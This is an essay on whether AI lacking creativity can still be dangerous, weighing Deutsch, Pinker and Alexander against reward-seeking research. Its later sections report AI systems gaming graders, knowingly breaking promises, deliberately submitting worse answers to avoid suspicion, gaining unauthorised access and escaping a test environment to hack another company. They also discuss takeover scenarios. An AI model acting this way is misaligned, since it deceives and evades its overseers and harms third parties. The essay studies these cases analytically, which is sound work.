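In *What Is Creativity?* (2026), Federico Aschieri distinguishes analytic from synthetic intelligence. Analytic intelligence solves problems with concepts already present in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques, while synthetic intelligence creates general new concepts that are worthwhile in themselves. He classes the summer's AI results as analytic, including a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this 1973 conjecture, any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts has a list of cycles that uses every link exactly twice. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ran 64 copies of itself on different approaches and reduced the problem to linear algebra, a standard tool.

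Aschieri's example of synthetic intelligence is linear algebra. Leibniz and Cramer used arrays of numbers to solve equations, Cayley and others made the matrix an object of study in the nineteenth century, and Peano defined vector spaces in 1888. Much of this work came long before the problems it later helped to solve. Aschieri thinks reinforcement learning discourages such work, because a model that spends 10,000 steps developing a new framework before solving any part of the assigned problem gets no reward for those steps.

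He also raises an objection to his own argument. Students train on set problems too, and many have their first deep ideas during a doctorate, when they have years to spend on one question. Models that run for weeks or months might develop the same way, though he thinks their limited memory could prevent it. He expects to know by the end of 2027.

The distinction is hard to apply to particular results because a mathematical definition is always an abbreviation. If we replaced the word "matrix" everywhere with a description of a grid of numbers, every theorem would remain true. So we cannot use logic to determine whether a concept is new in the sense that matters, and have to judge by whether people find it useful. A reader who replied to Aschieri added that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture depended on Richard Hamilton's earlier work on Ricci flow. By a strict standard, some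 of the most admired human mathematics would be analytic.

Aschieri's standard is still reasonable, and current systems have not clearly met it. But he doesn't claim that they never will. His argument supports the weak incapacity premise, and he treats the strong one as an empirical question.

### A community that invents new language

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks the missing ingredient is social. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, published in September 2026, he discusses BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its users gave it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide for himself which observations to trust and what counted as a result.

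Collins calls a field closed when its entities and rules are settled, as in chess. He counts mathematical problems and protein folding as closed, and he accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed fields that people have not made and perhaps cannot make. In other fields, scientists are still arguing about what to look for and developing new language as they do. Collins locates intelligence more in human groups than in individual brains. A person picks up a group's knowledge by living among its members, whereas a language model only imitates the way they talk.

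The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are therefore no evidence against him. Robin's work on eye disease is a slightly better test, because biologists cannot check a hypothesis by computation. But people chose the disease and ran the experiments, and the measurements were a kind biologists already use. Collins would probably call that a fairly closed field too.

His view does little to support Deutsch's, however. If a scientist becomes creative by joining a community, then AI systems might gain what they lack by taking part in laboratories and arguments for years. That would be slow, but it would not require a philosophical breakthrough about how minds work. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks the right program would make a computer a thinker.

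### Choosing the problem

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda for November's results, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the output. For example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for placing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work.

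Deutsch has said for years that thinkers choose their own problems, so he did not invent this defence after losing the argument about the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it gave its model in October. But nobody asked Claude in August to improve the bound on the share of zeros on the critical line. It found that problem while trying unsuccessfully to prove the whole hypothesis. In Popper's schema, new problems arise in this way, from attempts to solve old ones. A defender can fairly reply that Claude was still pursuing the aim Sumner gave it, but doctoral students often find a thesis topic by failing at the problem a supervisor suggested.

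Developers may also have trained a system not to do something it could do. Companies sell models that follow instructions, so the fact that these models rarely set their own agendas is weak evidence that they can't.

### Häggström on moving goalposts

Within a week of the Riemann announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently come up with a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied on his blog that goalpost-moving had never been so "intense and frantic". He imagined the same colleague, a few years from now, dismissing an AI's project to surround the Sun with solar collectors as routine engineering.

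His better argument is that a question takes years to acquire the standing of the Riemann hypothesis, as people try it, fail, and find that other things depend on it. The best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. Even if one of them had posed an equally deep question in the spring, nobody could know that yet, so AI fails the colleague's test "almost by definition". He also thought his colleague was confusing creativity in general with the kinds that suited the colleague's own taste.

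Complaints about moving goalposts are older than these results. In *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from the time of GPT-3, a commenter compared the sceptics' position to a "god of the gaps", because sceptics stopped counting each new ability once a model had it.

Changing a test can be reasonable and honest. When computers beat people at chess by searching millions of positions, we learned that chess needs less general intelligence than people had supposed. But a critic who drops a test should be able to say what showed it was a bad one, and then commit to a better one. Häggström's colleague did name a test, but no system could pass it this year.

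His point about time does not apply to Deutsch's criterion, because we can ask why a system chose a question before the question becomes famous. To answer that, we need some way of finding out what happened inside the system.

### Why Deutsch thinks no behavioural test is possible

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no test of behaviour can establish general intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden program and tries to tell them apart. If the program makes a joke that a programmer wrote in advance, the wit was the programmer's. The judge would see the same words if the program had created the joke itself, and so cannot tell how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created.

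Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021) quotes an essay in which he raises two further objections. The test needs a judge who can already think, and it assumes without good reason that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge uncertain. He regards disobedience as a mark of a thinking being, but says a test of it would be paradoxical, like a compulsory school subject called Disobedience with an exam at the end of term. The same objection could be made to telling a model to choose its own problem, since the model would be following an instruction. But we credit students with choosing a topic even when a supervisor told them to find one.

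Deutsch would not accept signs of self-awareness either. A LessWrong post on *Creative blocks* quotes him saying that developers could easily program a computer to pass the mirror test, in which an animal or machine uses its reflection to learn about itself.

He is right that behaviour can't prove creativity. Tests are also a problem for people who define AGI by capability. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers had warned that the model's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts.

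Behaviour can still be evidence, and solving an open problem is better evidence than holding a conversation. No programmer could have hidden the unit distance construction in the model's input, because nobody had found it yet. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* made a similar point about Deutsch's dark matter example, saying that an explanation of dark matter, unlike a conversation, does not need people to test it. Astronomers would still have to make the observations, but their opinion of the machine would not affect the result.

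Deutsch could answer that the training text contained the ingredients, and that the knowledge was already there implicitly. This answer is weak by his own standards, because it could account for any output unless whoever gives it can point to where the knowledge was. He rejects the Demeter myth because a storyteller can adjust it to fit any facts. For the unit distance proof, we can partly locate the knowledge. The theory of towers of fields and Erdős's problem were both in the literature, but the idea of using the theory to attack the problem in this way apparently was not.

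Deutsch once proposed an experiment to keep people's knowledge out of a system. Researchers who "evolve" programs for walking robots usually begin with a good deal of clever code. He suggested replacing that code with random numbers to see whether mutation and selection alone would improve the robot's walking. He expected this to fail and accepted that success would count against his view. So he thinks we can sometimes find out where the knowledge came from by controlling what goes into the system.

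### What Deutsch accepted from Altman

In Berlin on 24 September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch, who had joined live from Oxford, to imagine that in a few years GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, a theory that would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. In this scenario, the model could also explain how it did it, what problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on them, but "it still just looked like a language model output", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*. Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince Deutsch, who agreed that it would.

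Deutsch accepted more demanding conditions than Windows Central's headline suggests, because the headline leaves out the story and makes solving quantum gravity seem enough. The solution has to be real, and the model has to have reasons for choosing the problem and a history of working on it. But Deutsch did not insist on a new kind of machine. He accepted that something that still looked like a language model could convince him, which is hard to reconcile with the strong incapacity premise if GPT-8 is a product of the same kind of training. He may have been thinking of a model with some new idea inside it, or simply granting the supposition.

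He later argued that nobody can test for AGI the way they would test software. "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story," he wrote, according to The Decoder. He contrasted choosing motivations with mechanically translating prompts into output.

His two positions are consistent if the story counts as evidence of how the solution came about, rather than as another result to be judged. But the story is also output, and a model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could invent a convincing one. People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking. It would be better to compare the story with records of the steps the model took. OpenAI's edited account of those steps for the unit distance proof could not explain why the model chose the problem, because the problem was assigned.

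### A quantum gravity paper with GPT-6 Astra

Fourteen months after the Berlin conversation, a quantum gravity paper appeared that credited an OpenAI model with some of the work. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts with a region of spacetime bounded by paths of light rays. Einstein's equations constrain the gravitational field on that boundary. Chandrasekaran solves those constraints in the classical theory, then turns the remaining free quantities into quantum ones. He derives a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual approximation gives an infinite one. He also obtains the known formula for the entropy of a black hole.

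Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a competing approach, thinks the paper does not come close to establishing a theory of quantum gravity. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he proposes three checks that any candidate should pass:

- It should derive a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states. Chandrasekaran uses an older argument instead, which depends on a region having finitely many independent states, and Oppenheim says the proof of that assumes what it sets out to show.
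- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, whose laws do not depend on how we label points in spacetime. Oppenheim says the paper adopts this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
- It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. Oppenheim says the argument for this relies on an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work.

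Even a correct theory would not have met the conditions Deutsch accepted. Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months of back and forth that used about 400 million tokens. He does not suggest that it chose the problem. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean, so if GPT-8 produced a theory of quantum gravity, physicists might need years to agree that it was right.

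### Applying Popper's rule

Popper asked scientists to say in advance what observations would make them give up a theory. He allowed them to repair a theory after a failed prediction if the repair could itself be tested. Le Verrier's proposal of an unseen planet was a legitimate repair to Newton's theory, because astronomers could look for the planet.

By this rule, the strong incapacity premise is testable on its own. It says that no amount of similar training will ever produce a creative system, so one such system would refute it. It becomes untestable when combined with the view that no behaviour can show creativity, because nobody could then recognise such a system. Popper did not think that untestable ideas were meaningless, and people can still criticise them by argument. But a defender of both views cannot cite the absence of creative machines as evidence, because no possible observation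 would have revealed one.

The table separates the parts of the claim by what would count against them.

| Part of the claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model will not prove the Riemann hypothesis | A proof | Refuted, though a mathematician guided the model |
| Models can only repeat answers from their training text | A correct answer to an open problem | Refuted many times |
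| Training cannot produce a system that creates important new concepts | Specialists adopting a concept that such a system introduced | Open |
| Training cannot produce a system that finds worthwhile problems | Specialists taking up questions that such a system raised | Open, with Claude's August result as a partial case |
| Training cannot produce a system that explains the physical world in a new way | A new explanation from such a system that survives experiments | Open |
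| General intelligence is creativity in Deutsch's sense | No observation, because it is a definition | Not testable |
| No behaviour can establish creativity | No observation of behaviour | Not testable |

### Tests that could settle the open parts

Researchers could test how well models choose problems without waiting for any question to become famous. They could ask models and mathematicians for new conjectures in the same field, remove the names, and let specialists decide which to work on. A year later the researchers could count how many conjectures turned out to be false or trivial and how many led to further work. Models would have to match people at finding questions that lead to further work, across several fields, because producing conjectures is not enough. In the 1980s a program called Graffiti generated conjectures in graph theory that mathematicians found worth studying, and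 few people would call it a thinker. To address the objection about instructions, the researchers could also look for good questions that models raised while doing something else.

New concepts take longer to judge. Mathematicians could keep a public list of definitions that first appeared in a model's work and record which ones others later used on different problems. Aschieri's deadline of the end of 2027 is probably too early for this, given how long people took to adopt Grassmann's ideas about vector spaces after he published them in 1844.

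The most direct test, following the idea behind Deutsch's robot experiment, would be to train a model only on text from before 1915, give it the records of Mercury's orbit, and see whether it arrived at curved spacetime. If no later text had slipped in and the researchers' questions and rewards had not hinted at the answer, success would be very hard to explain as recombined knowledge of general relativity. Failure would mean much less, because the surviving text from before 1915 is tiny compared with what current models train on, and nearly all the physicists of the time failed as well. Popperians should accept that one success would refute the strong premise, even though no number of failures could prove it.

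## Can an AI without creativity pursue harmful goals?

Even if all those tests came out in Deutsch's favour and current AI had no creativity in his sense, we would still need the danger premise to conclude that it cannot be a dangerous agent. This premise holds that only a creative entity could be dangerous in its own right.

### The case for the premise

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that fears of an AI takeover depend on an ambiguity in the word "goal". People say an AI system has goals, then imagine an autonomous agent with drives like ours, and soon expect it to be selfish and hungry for power. An animal has interests because its survival is at stake, but Boudry sees nothing comparable at stake for a language model. He accepts that a model can imitate a deceptive person, and that this can be worrying, but denies that the deception serves any selfish goal.

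Critical rationalists can reach a similar conclusion from Deutsch's view that thinking consists mainly of choosing one's motivations. On this view, a language model gets its aims from its developers and the user's prompt rather than choosing them. If it does harm, it is a faulty tool, like a car with bad brakes, and engineers know how to deal with those. To turn against its makers, it would have to reject the aims they gave it and adopt others, which Deutsch thinks it cannot do.

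A defender can also argue that people would be able to stop an uncreative system that started to do harm, whether or not its goals were real. The system would have only the knowledge it already contained, while people could create new knowledge and would sooner or later find a countermeasure it could not overcome.

### Choosing an end and pursuing one

The premise conflates choosing a goal, acting to reach a goal, and causing harm in the process. A system pursues a goal, in the sense that matters for safety, if its behaviour changes with circumstances in ways that keep producing the same result. A thermostat does this when it turns up the heating because someone has opened a window, although it did not choose the target temperature.

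Viruses don't make choices, but natural selection has given them ways to enter cells and spread to new hosts. When many people become immune to one strain of flu, variants that escape the immunity spread instead. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. People defeated it by creating new knowledge, as the argument about countermeasures predicts, but the World Health Organization did not declare it eradicated until 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner tested his vaccine.

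A trading program is closer to current AI. Suppose a bank trains one by reinforcement learning and scores it on its daily profit. By trial and error, the program learns to place large orders and then cancel them, which misleads other traders about demand and moves prices in its favour. Regulators call this spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States. Nobody told the program to deceive anyone, and it did not choose profit as its goal. If the bank blocks this trick and continues the training, the program may well find another. The traders on the other side lose as much money as they would to a human fraudster.

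The bank chose the score, but a system can learn to pursue something other than its score, so a defender can't assume that the bank also chose the goal. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. The researchers didn't want it to have that goal, and it was not capable of choosing the goal itself. So an AI system can pursue a goal that neither it nor any person chose.

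The premise therefore has two readings. If a dangerous agent "in its own right" means one that chose its own ends, the premise is true by definition, but it gives no reason to think systems like the trading program are safe. If the phrase covers any AI system that does serious harm by pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, evidence can count against the premise.

### Models that learn to please their grader

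In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two strategies produce the same output, so nobody can tell them apart by watching the model work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents about a disagreement over programming style. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones.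 In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code. The documents covered only what each side preferred, not how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour from them.

Let R₁ be the share of programs with mostly single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ the share when the grader prefers double ones. The researchers compared the two with

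gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A gap of zero means the swap made no difference, and a positive gap means the model tended to follow the grader against the leadership. Log odds keep the measure usable when a model already uses one style almost all the time, since a share of 97 per cent has little room to rise.

To check the method, the researchers first trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

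They then examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run developed the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. They made 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three features of programming style, every pairing of four authorities, and both directions of each disagreement. The fourth authority, a fictional European law on programming style, was a control. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. When the documents set only users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little.

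### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

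| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model had learned about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by more than 60 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned from any of the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. Their effect shows that its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model wrote "This is explicit deception" and carried on. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

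They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this training, and did not replicate the effect. This was one person's project during a course, and the amount or variety of training may explain the difference. Until more people repeat the experiment on other models, it is safer to say that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking than that it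 generally does.

These experiments don't depend on whether o3 had creativity in Deutsch's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by whether a model's behaviour changes with what it represents the grader as rewarding. Boudry could say that o3 didn't want the grader's approval the way a person would, but the definition doesn't require that. The supervisor who relied on the promise would be misled in either case.

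### Why the habit spreads in training

Nobody at OpenAI asked for a model that put its grader first, but a trait can spread through training without anyone wanting it. Suppose a model reasons about what the grader will check in 20 of its 100 attempts at a task. Of those 20 attempts, 15 succeed, compared with 40 of the other 80. If the next version of the model learns only from the 55 successes, the trait will be present in 15 of 55 attempts, or 27 per cent. If the success rates stay the same, that share will rise to about 94 per cent after ten rounds.

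Biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe the same process in evolution. Its main term is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if not, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when attempts with the trait receive more reinforcement than others. In the example it is 0.04 and w̄ is 0.55, so the share of attempts with the trait rises by about 7 percentage points, from 20 to 27 percent. A second term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

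*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. It tracked features of the model's internal activity, including one that initially correlated with correct answers, one that initially correlated with wrong answers and a neutral one. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which training moved it, though the size and path of the change varied. These features were not harmful goals, so the result supports the mechanism but not any prediction of danger.

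Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The researchers tested it on different reinforcement learning set-ups.

Varied training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 training attempts all concern one task, a trick that works only on that task can receive all the reinforcement. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each such trick can be reinforced in only about ten attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in all 10,000.

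In the toy model, enough variety in the tasks will make reasoning about reward dominate, even if it is very rare before training. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability of such reasoning, is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. So each time that probability falls by a given factor, the variety must grow by a roughly fixed factor to compensate.

Variety in training environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honesty, because honest work on the task also succeeds across many environments. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than good work. Training with graders that never made this mistake would give reward-seeking no advantage, but it would not remove it either.

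### Agents that acted against instructions

Developers and outside evaluators have seen similar behaviour in models that were not trained specifically for research on it, and Højmark and colleagues collect several cases. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model tried to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

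Anthropic has also looked for such behaviour inside its models. In about 5 per cent of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is evidence against the idea that a model only repeats the words of someone who thinks about graders.

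*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a more controlled study, in which models were trained on four games, each with a different loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists everyday versions of the same behaviour in current systems, such as writing code that passes only the tests it will face, or playing down problems in a report. It describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like a motivation to do well in training and evaluation.

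In the most serious incident, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated test of its hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Brinsa 2026, *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*). OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what its models could do. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. Brinsa points out that the models had developed no political agenda of their own.

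It is unclear how much of this was the agent's doing and how much was due to poor security. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted to several incidents in which models on internal cybersecurity tests hacked outside sites. He writes that these incidents could mean either that the companies run careless tests on badly secured networks or that their models are close to escaping control. Both companies favour the second explanation, and Sam mentions the cynical suspicion that the admissions were publicity stunts.

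The explanations partly overlap. Better security might have kept the agent inside the test, but weak security matters only if the agent keeps working towards its objective. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent pursued its assigned aim, success at hacking, against a company that nobody had meant it to attack. This suggests something narrower than an escape by a machine with its own plans, because the harm did not require the agent to choose its aim or to reject its makers' instructions on principle.

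The incidents also don't show that most models behave badly most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), a safety researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in November 2025, though he remained very worried about future ones. The 2026 incidents came later but are compatible with his assessment, since a model that usually does what people want can still fail badly on particular kinds of task.

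### Do staged tests provoke the behaviour?

Sceptics can object that researchers create much of this evidence. Researchers trained the o3 snapshots on invented documents about what graders reward, then gave them a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. On tasks chosen to reveal reward-seeking, two of the snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. Those figures are weak evidence of how often a model would do so in an office.

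The objection is right about how often such behaviour occurs, but the premise is that only a creative entity can pursue harmful goals that its makers did not intend. A provoked case counts against that premise as much as a spontaneous one. The design of the o3 experiment also answers part of the objection. Both copies of the model faced the same promise and the same pressure, and differed only in what the documents had taught them about the grader and the leadership, so the promise and the pressure cannot explain the difference between 87 and 9 per cent.

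Staging can also hide bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a set-up as a test, including one that chose to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. A reward-seeking model may therefore score well on a test of reward-seeking, so good results on staged tests are less reassuring than they look. The METR and Anthropic cases answer the objection differently, because their tasks were not invitations to cheat. But they were still training or evaluation tasks, and evidence from ordinary use would be more persuasive about the size of the risk.

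### Could people always outwit it?

These cases involve cheating, broken promises and one serious break-in. None of them shows an uncreative system defeating people who were determined to stop it, so the argument about countermeasures is still a reason to doubt that such a system could cause a catastrophe.

But that argument conflicts with the usual defence of the incapacity premise. AI systems found a 3-SAT algorithm and a unit distance construction that specialists had missed for decades. If those results count as creative, the incapacity premise is false. If they do not, then a system without creativity can find effective methods that nobody expected, and people cannot rely on always being the first to think of something new. A defender who keeps both premises has to explain why uncreative search works so well on open problems in mathematics but would fail to find ways to avoid being stopped.

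One possible explanation is that mathematics has fixed rules, while people in a real conflict can change the situation. Nobody can beat the best chess programs by inventing a new strategy during the game, but a person can still unplug the computer. This explanation is reasonable for one program on one machine, but it weakens as companies give agents access to more systems and as agents act faster than people can follow. Hugging Face finished reconstructing the 17,600 actions of OpenAI's agent only after the break-in was over.

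### Pinker and Alexander on the will to dominate

Steven Pinker doubts the danger because he thinks intelligence doesn't supply goals, a reason unrelated to creativity. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, which comes from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, compares the fear of robot domination to the worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day attack our cattle. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, natural selection gave people both intelligence and a taste for dominance, and he sees no reason for an artificial system to have the second.

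Pinker defended his scepticism again in the autumn of 2026, in an exchange with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In one ending of that scenario, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it, then exterminates humanity because people are in its way. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous", though the essay's subtitle acknowledged that the dangers of AI are real. Two months later, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

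Part of their disagreement is about how capable AI can become. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that he sees no convincing reason for progress to stop at the human level. He also argued that the models best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, which suggests a general ability. If he is right, AI will be better at reaching whatever goals it has, but we can't infer from this what those goals will be.

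Alexander argues that a machine can have aims its builders never intended, according to the summary in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice that awards the contest to Pinker. The agent that ran to the right and the o3 snapshots support Alexander on this point. Pinker is right that goals are separate from intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a system learns the goals people meant to give it.

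Alexander's argument also does not require an AI that wants power for its own sake. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them as means. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker could, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the process that rewards it. This is more speculative than the claim that models seek reward, because the o3 experiments tested nothing so ambitious.

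Some writers expect competition to give AI the selfishness that Pinker thinks it lacks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in a paper that competition between companies and between militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will favour selfish ones. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that discusses the paper, starts from the opposite assumption, that in AI intelligence is separate from survival and can serve any goal we set. Reinforcement learning also selects, but for reward rather than survival. On that basis we should expect models that are good at pleasing graders sooner than models that want to rule.

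Pinker and Deutsch agree that present fears are exaggerated, but their reasons conflict. Pinker thinks a system could be far more intelligent than people and still want nothing of its own, while Deutsch thinks a system that cannot choose its motivations is not thinking at all. Pinker's argument would therefore still apply after a creativity breakthrough, but Deutsch's would not. Pinker also has to account for any goals that training produces by accident, because he cannot argue that the system is too unintelligent to have them.

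The two also disagree about safeguards. According to Robbins, Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. This disagreement is mostly about institutions and incentives, and a theory of creativity would not settle it.

### Harm that people choose

The danger premise doesn't cover people who use AI to do harm. A criminal who asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software supplies the motive and the target, and can supply any creativity the attack requires, so the model needs only skill. The agent in the Hugging Face incident exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so a model without an agenda of its own can already supply that skill.

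A company can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in its own software before anyone attacks it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets access to the models first and how quickly people install the fixes. Neither factor depends on whether the models can create explanations.

Most sceptics about rogue AI accept that people can misuse machines. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said the danger lay in "what man makes of" the machine. Deutsch likewise treats the safety of ordinary AI as a real engineering subject. Accepting all four premises gives no reason to oppose precautions against misuse, such as testing a model's hacking ability before release or limiting who can use it.

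Misuse and agentic risk also overlap more than the premise suggests. Suppose a company tells an agent to win as many customers as possible, and the agent does so by breaking into a competitor's records. The company chose the goal but may not have intended the method, so the harm is partly the company's responsibility and partly a failure of the agent's training. Such cases are likely to become more common as people give agents longer tasks with less supervision.

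## Would a creative AI be a person rather than a danger?

In the chapter *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that a creative machine would be a person, and about as dangerous as other people. In his view, developers who tried to control its mind would be doing wrong, and would also give it a reason to turn against them. If he is right, much of the research on controlling a future AGI would increase the danger.

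### Why it would count as a person

Deutsch argues that if Popper was right about how knowledge grows, any brain or computer that thinks must do so in the same basic way. He says we can understand such beings only with concepts like culture, morality and disobedience, so he calls all of them people. He also thinks the mind is nothing but computation, and in his dialogue with Pinker, which Walker hosted, he concluded that an AGI would have feelings too. Pinker replied that a machine might solve every problem we set it with "no one home" to suffer, and that nobody can settle the question.

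Deutsch does not regard present AI as a person. He writes that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but does it no harm. But he argues that building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be wrong in the same way as bringing up a child to be incapable of deciding what to do with his life. An AGI like that would be a person with the right to rebel, and he thinks that sooner or later some would. He told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause disaster.

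His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and membership of an open society. He still expects some AGI criminals, but thinks courts could fine them, which would reduce the computing hardware they could afford.

### Can a creative mind be obedient?

Pinker asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave. Like Hume, he treats goals as separate from intelligence, so a machine that was never given a desire for freedom might work happily forever. Deutsch answered that a creative system cannot be obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need. For example, nobody planning in 1900 for the electricity supply of 2000 would have mentioned uranium, but a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

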